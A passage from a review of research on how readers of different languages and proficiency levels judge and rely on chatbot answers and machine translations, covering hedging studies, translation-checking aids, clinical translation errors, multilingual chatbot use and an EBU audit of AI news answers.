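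When the researchers compared each French speaker's choices in the two languages, boosters had roughly the same effect in French as in English. Reliance on boosters is 12 percentage points lower in the French column than in the English one, but this comparison is misleading because the English figure is an average over all three groups. The French speakers were apparently more cautious in both languages, and their higher risk comes from GPT-4o's errors. German speakers relied on boosters less in German than in English, while Japanese speakers relied more on boosted, moderate and hedged answers alike when they read Japanese.

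### Why hedging in Japanese did not protect readers

GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, but Rathi and colleagues found that the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They attribute this to how routinely Japanese speakers hedge, which teaches readers to treat a frequent "I think" at the end of a sentence as politeness. Readers' habit of discounting hedges would then cancel out the effect of the model's extra ones.

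This is plausible, but the Japanese and English hedges were not equivalent. GPT-4o's most common Japanese hedges were mostly variants of *to omou* ("I think"), while its most common English ones included "It could be" and "It might be". In French and German, the annotators classed a simple "I think it's..." as moderate. The Japanese hedges may therefore have been milder, in which case readers who relied on them more were reading them correctly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to match the phrases by how much doubt they express. Either way, a developer who wants Japanese readers to check an answer probably needs a stronger phrase than *to omou*.

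The 11.7% is not itself evidence that hedging fails, because the formula covers only boosted answers. It doesn't change if a model boosts one answer in a hundred or all of them. To allow for this, the risk can be multiplied by how often GPT-4o used boosters:

- In English, it boosted 42% of the answers that had a phrase of certainty, so about 3.1% of those answers were boosted, wrong and relied on.
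- In Japanese, it hedged 59%, so it can have boosted at most 41%, which would give 4.8%.
- At a booster share of 27%, the Japanese figure would be the same as the English one.

A full comparison would also include the hedged and moderate answers, with their own error and reliance rates. The direct finding that people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese is better evidence that hedging gave little protection.

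### How far the risk figure can be trusted

The two rates in the formula come from different kinds of questions. GPT-4o's errors were on exam questions in dozens of subjects, including medicine and law, while people's choices were on geography trivia. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that reliance on the same phrases varied by subject and was about 10% higher for questions that involved calculation. Someone who accepts "I'm sure it's..." for the capital of Malawi may be more careful about a drug dose.

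*Rel-A.I.* also found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the agent usually sounded very sure than when it usually sounded unsure. People evidently judge a phrase against the agent's other answers. Rathi and colleagues showed participants the same mix of phrases in every language, not the mix GPT-4o had produced. After an hour with a chatbot that hedges 59% of its Japanese answers, a user might respond to its rare boosters quite differently than these participants did.

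Participants never saw the answers, so they could not notice errors. This design isolates the effect of the wording, but it also means that people must rely on right and wrong answers equally often. In real use, someone who reads that the capital of Australia is Sydney may know that it is Canberra, so the formula probably overstates the risk on familiar subjects. Hedges had a weak effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the formula may also overstate how much the choice of phrase matters once people read a full explanation.

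A higher risk figure isn't always worse for users, either. By the same arithmetic, out of 100 boosted answers, people would rely on about 59 correct ones in English and about 67 in Japanese. In Japanese, then, they would rely on four more wrong answers but also eight more right ones. The extra right answers outweigh the extra wrong ones for trivia, but not when a wrong answer could do serious harm, as when a man on warfarin asks about painkillers.

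GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and newer models very likely get a smaller share of their boosted answers wrong. The other factor in the formula depends on people's habits, and people have little reason to become more careful as models improve. So the 7.5% and 11.7% are out of date as risk estimates, but the difference in how people responded to the two languages may well persist.

The main limitation is that the researchers excluded anyone who rated their own proficiency below C1, so the study shows an effect of the output language among fluent readers but can't show an effect of low proficiency. If English was a second language for most participants, and reading in a second language generally made people more trusting, all three groups should have relied more on the English answers. German speakers did for boosted answers, but Japanese speakers did the opposite. This hints that, for fluent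 readers, the particular language matters more than whether it is their first or second.

### Health workers who read Hindi

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, in northern India, in August 2024 for *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. These women advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth, and most had a middle- or high-school education. Each looked at four mock-ups of a WhatsApp conversation with a chatbot about her field of work, with the whole answer shown, and said whether she would follow the advice. About half of the advice was wrong.

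On routine questions with a clear official answer, such as when to give a newborn the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, the workers would have followed 84.7% of the correct answers (50 of 59) and 58.7% of the incorrect ones (37 of 63). They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected only about four in ten wrong answers on subjects covered by their training. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family refuses a hospital birth, they would have followed 61.7% of the wrong answers.

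The chatbot's persona strongly affected how often the health workers accepted wrong answers. When it presented its advice as the experience of a fellow health worker, they accepted 18 of 20 wrong answers to routine questions (90%). When it cited the health department, they accepted 1 of 11 (9%). The exact percentages are unreliable because the samples are so small, but the contrast was just as large on the harder questions.

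Some workers said that the official tone had made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. This resembles the idea that effort makes readers more careful, which had mixed support in the reading experiments. Another, simpler explanation is that a health worker can compare a false claim about the department's guidelines with her training but cannot check what a colleague called Radhika supposedly did.

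The study doesn't isolate an effect of language. All the materials were in Hindi, and a researcher read the instructions aloud because literacy varied. The researchers recorded each worker's age, education and experience, but apparently not how well she read Hindi. Many people in rural Rajasthan speak Marwari, Mewari or another language at home, so Hindi may have been a second language for some workers. More educated workers seemed less likely to follow wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant, and education is only a rough measure of reading ability.

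Kim and colleagues' American participants accepted 67% of wrong answers from a search engine that never hedged. The difference between that figure and the 58.7% also shouldn't be attributed to Hindi, because the Indian workers answered questions from their own training, while the Americans faced unfamiliar medical questions.

### Readers with weaker proficiency

A limited search, mostly of preprints, found no study that showed the same chatbot answers to readers at B1 and C1 and counted how many wrong ones each group acted on. One may exist in a medical or language-teaching journal. The closest match was *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), which recorded how well its participants knew Spanish and English but tested machine translations rather than chatbot answers.

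Until someone runs that experiment, any estimate has to combine results from different groups of people. Fluent English readers in Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' first study already relied on nearly 90% of plain and boosted answers when they had only the wording to go by. Weak English can't raise that figure much. It could make a larger difference for hedged answers, because those readers chose to look up about 90% of them. The students in Belgrade, most of them at A2 or B1, often took "may" to mean that the writer was fairly sure. If chatbot users at that level do the same, they will probably rely on many hedged answers that a fluent reader would check. They may also miss contradictions and other clues in the text, and experiments that hide the answer can't measure this.

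Experience may not correct this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant that was always right far more than the one that was always wrong (67% against 21%). Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%. People who use a chatbot in two languages are therefore unlikely to learn that it makes more mistakes in one of them if they seldom find out which answers were wrong.

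## Translation experiments: judging output with little or no knowledge of one language

Machine translation makes it easier to separate a reader's language proficiency from knowledge of the subject, which few experiments can do. The original text contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge the translation, so what matters most is whether the reader knows both languages. Researchers also know where the errors are, sometimes because they planted them, and can show the same translation to people who know both languages and people who know only one.

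A fluency error makes a translation read badly, and an adequacy error changes its meaning. If a leaflet warns that ibuprofen is not safe and the translation says "Ibuprofen is also safe", the translation has an adequacy error but reads well.

A user's ability to catch translation errors also depends on which of the two languages they lack. A tourist who has a Spanish sign translated into English can't read the original but can at least notice clumsy English. A Portuguese speaker who has her symptoms translated into English for a doctor can read the original but not the translation.

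### Reading a translation from an unfamiliar language

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* studied how people judge translations from a language they know little or not at all, in an experiment at a language museum in Washington. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a short Spanish message about where she had been, with an English translation, and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish message, rated their confidence and learned whether they had chosen correctly.

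The translations in the first and last rounds were correct, and those in the middle two contained errors. Each visitor saw only one of three kinds of error:

- fluency errors, as in "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol" (the Spanish message said "tree")
- adequacy errors that did not favour the wrong picture
- adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong picture

The same mistranslation could be harmless or misleading, depending on the pictures. For example, a message that meant "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct picture showed a floor covered in characters. Some visitors saw it next to a picture of a girl looking at a newspaper, which didn't fit the wrong translation well. Others saw it next to a picture of a wall of handwritten sticky notes, which fit the wrong translation better.

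The results for the 452 visitors depended on how well they said they knew Spanish:

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Choice of picture with a misleading translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Less accurate |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Less accurate |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |

In the researchers' statistical model, misleading translations divided the odds of choosing the correct picture by about nine. Someone who chose correctly 90% of the time with good translations would therefore fall to about 50% with misleading ones, which is no better than guessing.

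Visitors who knew more Spanish were somewhat more confident in their choices. But translation errors didn't significantly change visitors' confidence, so those who chose the wrong picture because of a misleading translation felt little extra doubt.

The differences between the groups are less clear-cut than they look in the table. "No" means only that a group's ratings of the faulty translations did not differ significantly from its ratings of correct ones. The 63 visitors without Spanish were split across the three kinds of error, so only about 21 of them saw fluency errors. The researchers had checked beforehand that native English speakers could spot these errors from the English alone, so visitors should not have needed Spanish to notice "aol". Some may have noticed it but hesitated to criticise a translation from a language they didn't know. The group may also have been too small for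 the difference in ratings to reach significance.

The high-proficiency group was even smaller, with about 12 people for each kind of error. They must have noticed the errors quite reliably for the effect to be significant, but 12 people are too few to show that misleading translations did them no harm. The middle group is large but ranges from near-beginners to people who are almost fluent, so the study can't show how much Spanish a person needs to notice adequacy errors.

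The test sentences have problems too. One of the four harmless adequacy errors, "I listened to the babbles of a little baby", appears to be a correct translation. Some fluency errors also change the meaning, such as the one that turns a string instrument into a "bristle instrument". These flaws make the comparison between kinds of error less clear, but they don't affect the finding that misleading translations led people without good Spanish to the wrong picture.

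The paper concludes that people who didn't know Spanish well relied on bad translations because they couldn't judge them, not because they trusted them. This fits their lower confidence and the strategies they reported. Visitors could report going by intuition, comparing the Spanish with the English, or using their knowledge of Spanish. Those who had seen misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the two texts, but this didn't prevent mistakes by people without good Spanish.

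The task also forced visitors to rely on the translation, because they had to choose a picture in every round and couldn't look up words. A real tourist can ask a passer-by. The study therefore shows that distrust doesn't protect people who have nothing else to rely on, but it doesn't show how often people outside the museum are in that position.

Bad experiences changed visitors' attitudes only slightly. On a five-point scale, their willingness to use the translator again averaged 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after misleading adequacy errors and 3.00 after harmless ones. Clumsy wording that didn't affect their choice put them off at least as much as fluent mistranslations that led them to choose the wrong picture.

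### Misunderstandings in translated conversations

In a conversation, people can ask when something is unclear, which should help them catch errors. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, tested this with 19 pairs who role-played as landlord and tenant, client and cleaner, or parent and nanny. One person in each pair wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. Each person saw only Google Translate's version of the other's messages. The researchers then interviewed all 38 participants and showed them the original messages.

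One parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen, an adrenaline injector. The nanny, who read the message in Igbo, understood that the child was stubborn and replied that he could handle the children. The parent took this as reassurance and moved on. At the start of his interview, the nanny said "I understood everything", but he discovered the misunderstanding when he saw the original message.

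Participants judged translations by how well they read and fitted the conversation. This usually works, since garbled translations are often wrong, but it failed in the allergy conversation because both messages seemed to make sense. Unnoticed misunderstandings like this were rare in the 19 conversations, but the study could count only those that came up in the interviews, so there may have been more.

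Even when people noticed something was wrong, they seldom tried to clear it up. The researchers counted 60 messages where readers ignored the confusing part, 21 where they guessed what it meant and only 20 where they asked. Ignoring the confusing part is often sensible when the rest is enough to agree on a time to meet. But a relevant reply suggests to the sender that the reader understood the whole message.

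Some participants blamed the other person for the translator's mistakes. An Igbo-speaking tenant politely asked when someone could fix the ceiling, and the landlord read "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling". He was surprised by the tone but did not suspect the translation. A patient whose translated message sounds demanding could make a bad impression on a doctor without either of them realizing the translation was at fault.

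The participants who wrote in the other languages also knew English well, because the researchers needed people who could later compare the originals with the translations. This probably made the conversations easier than real ones, since a bilingual person can sometimes work out the original English from an overly literal translation, while a real tenant who needs a translator can't.

### Checking a translation one cannot read

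People who can't tell good writing from bad in a language can't use fluency to judge a translation into it. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested four aids for people in this position. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Participants saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They then decided again with one of the four aids.

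Bilingual annotators judged ten of the translations safe to share, including five with minor errors such as a misspelling. The other ten needed review, mostly because they left out or changed something important.

Two of the aids evaluated the translation directly. One highlighted suspected errors in the Spanish text, using colours to show how serious they were. The other was a short explanation in which a language model assessed the translation.

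The third aid was back-translation, in which a program translates the translation back into the original language so that the writer can compare it with what they wrote. Suppose the woman in Leeds writes in Portuguese that she stopped taking her medicine three days ago, but the English translation has "started" instead of "stopped". When a program translates the English back into Portuguese, she will see "started" and know that something went wrong.

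Back-translation can also raise false alarms, since the program may have made the mistake when translating back. More dangerously, it can hide an error. In Portugal, *estou constipada* means "I have a cold". A program might translate it as "I am constipated" and then translate that back as *estou constipada*, because *constipada* can mean constipated in Brazil. The user would see her own sentence and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

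The fourth aid, a question-answer table, builds on back-translation. A language model writes questions about the original sentence and answers each one twice, first from the original and then from the back-translation. For the woman's message, a question might be "What happened three days ago?", with the answers "She stopped taking the medicine" and "She started taking the medicine". The table in the experiment showed matching answers in orange and different ones in blue. This format directs the user to specific facts, so they don't have to compare two similar sentences word by word. But the table can miss an error if no question covers it, and it can't reveal an error that doesn't appear in the back-translation.

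| | Correct decisions before the aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Bad translations recognised with the aid | Good translations accepted with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 75.3% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 80.5% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 84.8% |

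Before they had any aid, participants recognised 50.9% of the bad translations and accepted 73.3% of the good ones. They did better than guessing, since they flagged bad translations about twice as often as good ones. Numbers, names and Spanish words that resemble English ones probably helped them. Someone who has a message translated into Chinese would have far fewer such clues.

The highlights did not improve decisions significantly, most likely because they marked words in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read. One participant called them useless because they didn't show what the highlighted words meant. A marked word could be a harmless slip or the opposite of what the original said, and participants had only the colour coding to help them tell which. Highlights are probably more useful to translators.

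The written explanations helped participants find bad translations about as well as the question-answer tables did, but they also led participants to reject some good ones. Participants changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases after reading an explanation, compared with 7.2% after seeing a back-translation. They still rated the explanations as helpful. One participant wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." That participant could not check the explanation's answers any more than the translation itself.

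Ki and colleagues consider the question-answer table the most effective aid because decisions were most accurate with it. But the people who got it had also been the most accurate before they saw it. Accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points with the table and by 11.3 with back-translation, and the final scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. The 18 people per aid are too few to show which of the two is better. Part of each gain may also come from looking at the same sentence a second time, since no group made the second decision without an aid.

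Even with the best aid, participants missed almost a third of the bad translations. The test may also have made back-translation look more effective than it is. The researchers had planted errors in existing translations and used Google Translate only to translate them back. When one program translates in both directions, it may misread a word the same way twice, as with *constipada*.

### Doctors and discharge instructions

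Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, studied real translation errors with higher stakes. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from an American hospital's discharge instructions for emergency patients into Chinese. Three bilingual doctors judged whether each translation was accurate and how much harm it could do. Then 65 doctors who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. These 65 doctors were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to ignore any legal rules about using imperfect translations.

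All the doctors first decided without help. Then 35 saw back-translations from Google Translate, and 30 saw labels from an automatic quality estimation system, which scores a translation without comparing it with a correct version. The labels showed whether the system judged the Chinese translation to have kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

Mehandru and colleagues scored the decisions by confidence, so that greater confidence raised the score for a correct decision and lowered it for a mistake. A score of 100 means being right every time with full confidence. By this measure, the quality labels clearly helped more than back-translation. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

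The results for individual sentences look very different:

| Content of the sentence | Possible harm from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy and which drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
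| Drink enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Do not drink or drive after taking a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The doctors did much better on the dangerous translations when they could see a back-translation. The system's labels were too favorable. Of the nine translations that could cause at least moderate harm, the system gave only two its lowest label, rated five as keeping most of the meaning, and rated two as fully consistent with the original. A doctor who trusted the labels would have handed over several of these translations.

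Back-translation did worse overall because it raised too many false alarms. About half of the 28 translations were accurate, and doctors with quality labels judged those better than doctors with back-translation did. In an overall score, withholding a good translation counts the same as handing over a dangerous one, so an aid can score higher even if it lets more dangerous errors through. How to weigh the two mistakes depends on what happens to a rejected translation. A false alarm does little harm if an interpreter can check the translation in ten minutes, but much more if the patient goes home with nothing in writing.

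An earlier study cited by Mehandru and colleagues found that 8% of sentences from such instructions could cause significant harm when Google Translate translated them into Chinese, compared with 2% for Spanish. For the six sentences in the table with at least moderate risk, the doctors made the right decision 87% of the time on average with back-translation and 46% with quality labels. If those rates held for all harmful sentences, doctors would miss harmful errors in about 1% of all the Chinese sentences with back-translation and 4% with labels. The true difference may be smaller, since the six sentences are examples and may have been picked because they were striking.

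The warning about ibuprofen is an exception, because most doctors in both groups made the wrong decision about it even though they certainly knew why some patients should avoid these drugs. Medical knowledge is of limited use to doctors who can't read the Chinese.

People with a moderate knowledge of the other language can also judge or correct the translation themselves. In *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had 45 Mandarin-speaking immigrants with medium English proficiency ask native English speakers for housing advice through a translation program. Some could edit the English before sending it, while others could only add a thumbs-up or thumbs-down visible to their partner.

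Those who could edit felt more in control of their messages, but they and their partners agreed less at the end about what mattered in choosing a home. Their average agreement score was 0.33 or 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for the pairs with thumbs. The researchers suspect that editing distracted people from the conversation. They did not check whether the thumbs were accurate, so the study can't show how well people with medium English recognise a bad translation. But it suggests they may do better to flag a doubtful sentence than to try to repair it.

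### When both texts are readable

Back-translation works only if people compare the two texts carefully. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* that even fluent readers may not do so. Their 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, saw an English text, a Chinese version and a final English version. They believed a program had translated the text into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared everything in advance. None reported knowing Chinese, but they only had to compare the two English texts. The experiment therefore concerns text difficulty and doesn't compare levels of proficiency.

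The original was either a simple story that ChatGPT wrote for primary school children or a passage from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. For each original, some participants saw an easy version that ChatGPT had simplified freely. Others saw a version in which a researcher had restored much of the missing content. Each participant rated two texts of the same difficulty from 1 (extremely poor) to 7 (excellent).

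| | Content words in common with the original | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Story, easy version | 38% | 5.27 |
| Story, restored version | 71% | 5.85 |
| *Meditations*, easy version | 14% | 5.21 |
| *Meditations*, restored version | 45% | 5.23 |

The first column gives the words that both texts share as a percentage of all the words in either text, leaving out words like "the" and "of".

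Participants preferred the version of the stories that kept more of the original. They rated both versions of the *Meditations* slightly better than "good", although the easy one had lost far more. Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that people can see the original but their overall judgement doesn't reflect what the output has kept or changed.

Participants may have found the *Meditations* too hard to compare closely, or they may have noticed the losses and preferred readable prose anyway, since they were asked only about overall quality. Shared words are an imperfect measure of meaning, because a good modern version of an old text will replace many of its words. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the easy and restored versions. They collected the two sets of ratings at different times between August 2023 and February 2025, and people's expectations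 of AI may have changed in between.

If difficulty is the explanation, the gap could be wider for second-language readers. A leaflet that a native speaker finds simple may be as hard for a B1 reader as Marcus Aurelius was for these participants. Showing such a reader the original next to a chatbot's summary might then not help much. The experiment didn't include such readers, so this is a guess.

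### From translations to chatbot answers

These results apply most directly when a chatbot translates, summarises or simplifies a text that the user supplies, because the output can be checked against the original. An aid such as a question-answer table can help with the comparison. If a chatbot summarised a leaflet about warfarin for the man in Leeds, the table could show the question "Which painkillers should you avoid?" with one answer from the leaflet and another from the summary, both in Portuguese. He would then compare two short phrases in his first language instead of two pages of English. This would work only if the Portuguese were accurate.

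But he asked a question, so there is no original text to check the answer against. The museum visitors who knew Spanish well could pick the right picture from the Spanish message alone, without the English translation. When a chatbot answers a question, readers can make such an independent check only if they know the subject. The difference between visitors with high and low proficiency is therefore a poor estimate, and probably an overestimate, of the difference between C1 and B1 readers of a chatbot's answer.

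Translating the answer into Portuguese would make it easier for him to read, but an accurate translation of the false sentence about ibuprofen would also be false. To use a question-answer table, the chatbot would need a second source in place of the original, such as the NHS page on warfarin, so that it could show him its own answer next to the one from the NHS. None of these experiments tested that, and it would work only for questions that a reliable source covers.

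## Field evidence: how multilingual people use chatbots, and audits of deployed assistants

In the experiments, researchers decided which language people read, but multilingual people usually choose for themselves when they use chatbots. Their choice affects both how often the chatbot is wrong and how easily they can check its answers. Studies of these users show which language they pick and what they do when the chatbot misunderstands them. Audits, in which researchers put realistic questions to widely used assistants and mark the answers, show how often they are wrong in each language.

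### Choosing a language

Many people on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole every day. The creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, has at most about 350,000 speakers, so there is little text to train models on. For *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 university students on the islands and had each chat with a bot.

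In the survey, 83% of the students named the creole as their usual language with friends and 74% with family, while 60% named Dutch for university. Two thirds named English for AI, the only part of their lives for which it was the most common answer.

Each student held two five-minute conversations, one about university and one about local food and customs. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, opened both conversations in English and was instructed to follow the student's language after that. Dutch and English made up 78% of the students' messages about university and 67% of those about food and customs. The combined share of the creole and Spanish rose from 15% to 24%. After correction for multiple tests, neither change was significant in the whole group. Nearly all of the rise in the creole and Spanish came from the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5, whose use of these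 languages rose from 3% to 22%. The share among the 24 Llama users stayed at about 24%. The researchers hadn't assigned the models at random, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

The English greeting probably pushed students towards English, so the survey is better evidence of their habits. Bush and colleagues suggest that the students expected the chatbot to work best in English, but didn't test this. In an exploratory analysis of 35 people, students who were more familiar with AI switched languages less often, perhaps because regular users settle on one language.

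Switching languages by topic could affect the accuracy of the replies. Models sometimes do better on local subjects in the local language, but they also tend to do worse in languages with little training text. It is unknown which effect is stronger for a question asked in Papiamentu about Curaçao's food, because the researchers analysed the students' messages but did not check whether the replies were true.

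An earlier study of programming students gives some of the reasons people prefer English. In *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier*, Prather, Leinonen and colleagues (2025) worked with students in Portugal, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia whose first languages were Portuguese, Chinese and Arabic. The students saw examples of what a program should do, such as turning "zoo" into "bqq" by moving each letter two places along the alphabet. They described the task in words, a model wrote the program from their description, and the system tested it.

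The students were told to write in their first language, so the study can't show which language they would have chosen. In a survey afterwards, several Arabic and Chinese speakers said they could express themselves better in their own language but got better results in English. One Chinese speaker found English slower but more accurate, because using it meant having to organise the request. The Portuguese speakers mostly found the exercise easy and did not describe this trade-off.

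The results fit these impressions only roughly. About 18% of the Portuguese prompts and 15% of the Chinese ones produced a working program, compared with 5% of the Arabic ones. However, the groups are hard to compare because the Arabic speakers were generating programs in Java and the others in Python, and the Chinese speakers were postgraduates. Only the Chinese speakers used English often enough to compare it with their own language. Six of their 26 mostly English prompts worked, as did six of their 40 Chinese prompts, but this is far too little data to show that English was better.

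Unlike most chatbot users, these students could also use tests to see within seconds whether a program worked, no matter how well they read English. A programmer can therefore find out by trial and error which language gets better results. Someone who asks about painkillers or tenancy law seldom gets such feedback and has to rely on a general belief that chatbots are better in English.

### When the better answer is harder to check

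That belief is mostly correct about the models. Whether acting on it helps a particular user depends on how many more errors the user misses in English. English gives the lower missed-error rate if:

(share missed in English ÷ share missed in the first language) < (error rate in the first language ÷ error rate in English)

Suppose that a chatbot gets 8% of answers wrong in Portuguese and 5% in English. A user who misses 40% of the errors in Portuguese accepts a wrong answer 3.2% of the time, and would do better in English as long as they missed fewer than 64% of the errors there. A user who misses 70% in Portuguese accepts a wrong answer 5.6% of the time, so they would do better in English even if they missed every error. People who know nothing about the subject catch few errors in any language, so they are better off using the language in which the chatbot makes the fewest.

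For weak readers, this rule favours English too much, because it leaves out correct answers that they misunderstand. A B1 reader who overlooks the "unless" in a correct sentence about dosage may come to as much harm as one who believes a false sentence.

The experiments on semantic illusions suggested that people who read their second language well miss roughly 0.8 to 1.3 times as many errors in it as in their first. If this holds for chatbot answers, English is the safer choice for these readers even when the chatbot is only moderately more accurate in English. No comparable figure exists for readers at A2 or B1.

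### Correcting a chatbot that misunderstands

Sometimes the chatbot's error is misunderstanding the user. Linguists who study conversation call the usual correction "third position repair". A person says something, the other person's reply reveals a misunderstanding, and the first speaker corrects it in the third turn ("No, I meant the pool, not the bill"). *When ChatGPT gets it wrong* (2026) examines how 30 Korean learners of English at levels A2, B1 and B2 made such corrections in spoken role-plays with ChatGPT-4. The recordings total more than 12.5 hours, about 25 minutes per learner.

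A misunderstanding like this should be easier to notice than a false statement about ibuprofen, because the speaker knows what she meant. Correcting it is harder. An A2 learner who notices the mistake may not have the words to explain it, or may decide that explaining isn't worth the trouble. Chatbots also misunderstand weaker speakers more often. A simple count of repairs can therefore mislead, because A2 learners could make twice as many repairs as B2 learners and still leave a larger share of the misunderstandings uncorrected.

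Written records have a similar weakness, because they show the corrections people made but not the problems they noticed and ignored. In the role-played translated conversations described earlier, readers ignored a confusing passage three times as often as they asked about it. *Examining University Students' Engagement with ChatGPT in English Essay Writing* compares the chat logs of ten advanced and ten intermediate learners in Korea, and adds interviews, which can reveal problems the learners ignored.

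Bush and colleagues also recorded a few repairs. One student wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish and typed "Speak Papiamentu!" Another wrote two words in Dutch, got a muddled reply that mixed languages, and answered in English, "I didn't understand the question." Such faults are obvious to anyone who knows the languages, so neither case shows whether the students would have noticed a wrong date in a fluent reply. Misunderstandings and replies in the wrong language accounted for only a small share of language switches. Most switches came after the chatbot asked a new question, but it had instructions to end every turn with a question, so this is weak evidence about why people switched.

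### Why trust surveys cannot fill the gap

These studies involve a few dozen students each, most of them already good at languages. Surveys reach far more people but may not show who checks chatbot answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, cites a survey from BBC research in the foreword to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025). Just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

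Suppose a survey like this compared people by first language, but trust depended only on age, with 48% of people under 35 and 30% of everyone else trusting AI completely. In a population where 30% are under 35, about 35% would trust AI completely, compared with about 41% in a younger immigrant group where 60% are under 35. The survey would find a difference of more than five points between the groups even though language had no effect.

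Comparisons between countries are worse, because income, education, age, language and the quality of the chatbot in that language all differ at once. People who live a day's journey from a doctor may trust a chatbot more because it is the best source they have. A survey could measure and adjust for some of these differences, but with one main language per country, it can't separate the effect of the language from everything else particular to that country.

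National surveys also tend to miss people who read English poorly, since they are less likely to fill in a questionnaire in English. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show how often people look something up.

### News answers in 14 languages

For its report, the EBU worked with the BBC and 21 other public broadcasters in 18 countries to audit chatbots' answers to news questions. In late May and early June 2025, they put the same 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Eighteen of the broadcasters translated the questions into their own language. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sources, context and whether they separated fact from opinion.

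Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The rate was 76% for Gemini and 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of questions in the wider set.

Each broadcaster rated answers in one language, except Finland's Yle, which rated Finnish and Swedish separately. This gives 23 sets of about 120 answers, and they varied widely:

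| Answers with a significant problem | All answers | Best set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Sources | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

With 120 answers, chance would normally move a rate of 45% by no more than about nine points in either direction, so it can't explain a range from 26% to 67%. But the EBU warns that the study was not designed to compare languages, and the broadcasters' results may also differ for other reasons. Some journalists may have marked more strictly than others. The questions also came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, as in "Use DW sources where possible", so a broadcaster whose website is hard for the assistants to search would get worse scores for sources in any language. Comparing broadcasters that worked in the same language, such as ARD and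 ZDF in German, would show how much of the range has causes other than the output language.

A press release from the EBU (2025) describes the problem less carefully, as "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The audit found errors in every language and every assistant, but it did not find that they were equally common, and Gemini's rate was about twice that of any other assistant.

The clearest difference by language is that answers in other languages were significantly more likely than answers in English to have no direct link to a source. This finding doesn't depend on a journalist's judgement, since a computer can search each answer for a web address. People who use the assistants in other languages therefore more often have no link to follow when they want to check an answer.

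Even when an answer has a source, the source may not be in the user's language. The Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries, although the questions had asked for GPB's own material. A reader who asked in Georgian and got an answer in fluent Georgian would still need English to check it.

The assistants have changed since mid-2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The EBU wanted to repeat the international study regularly, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures. The same article reports that 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's latest survey now use chatbots for news, which is a reason to want newer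 figures.

### Election answers in English and Spanish

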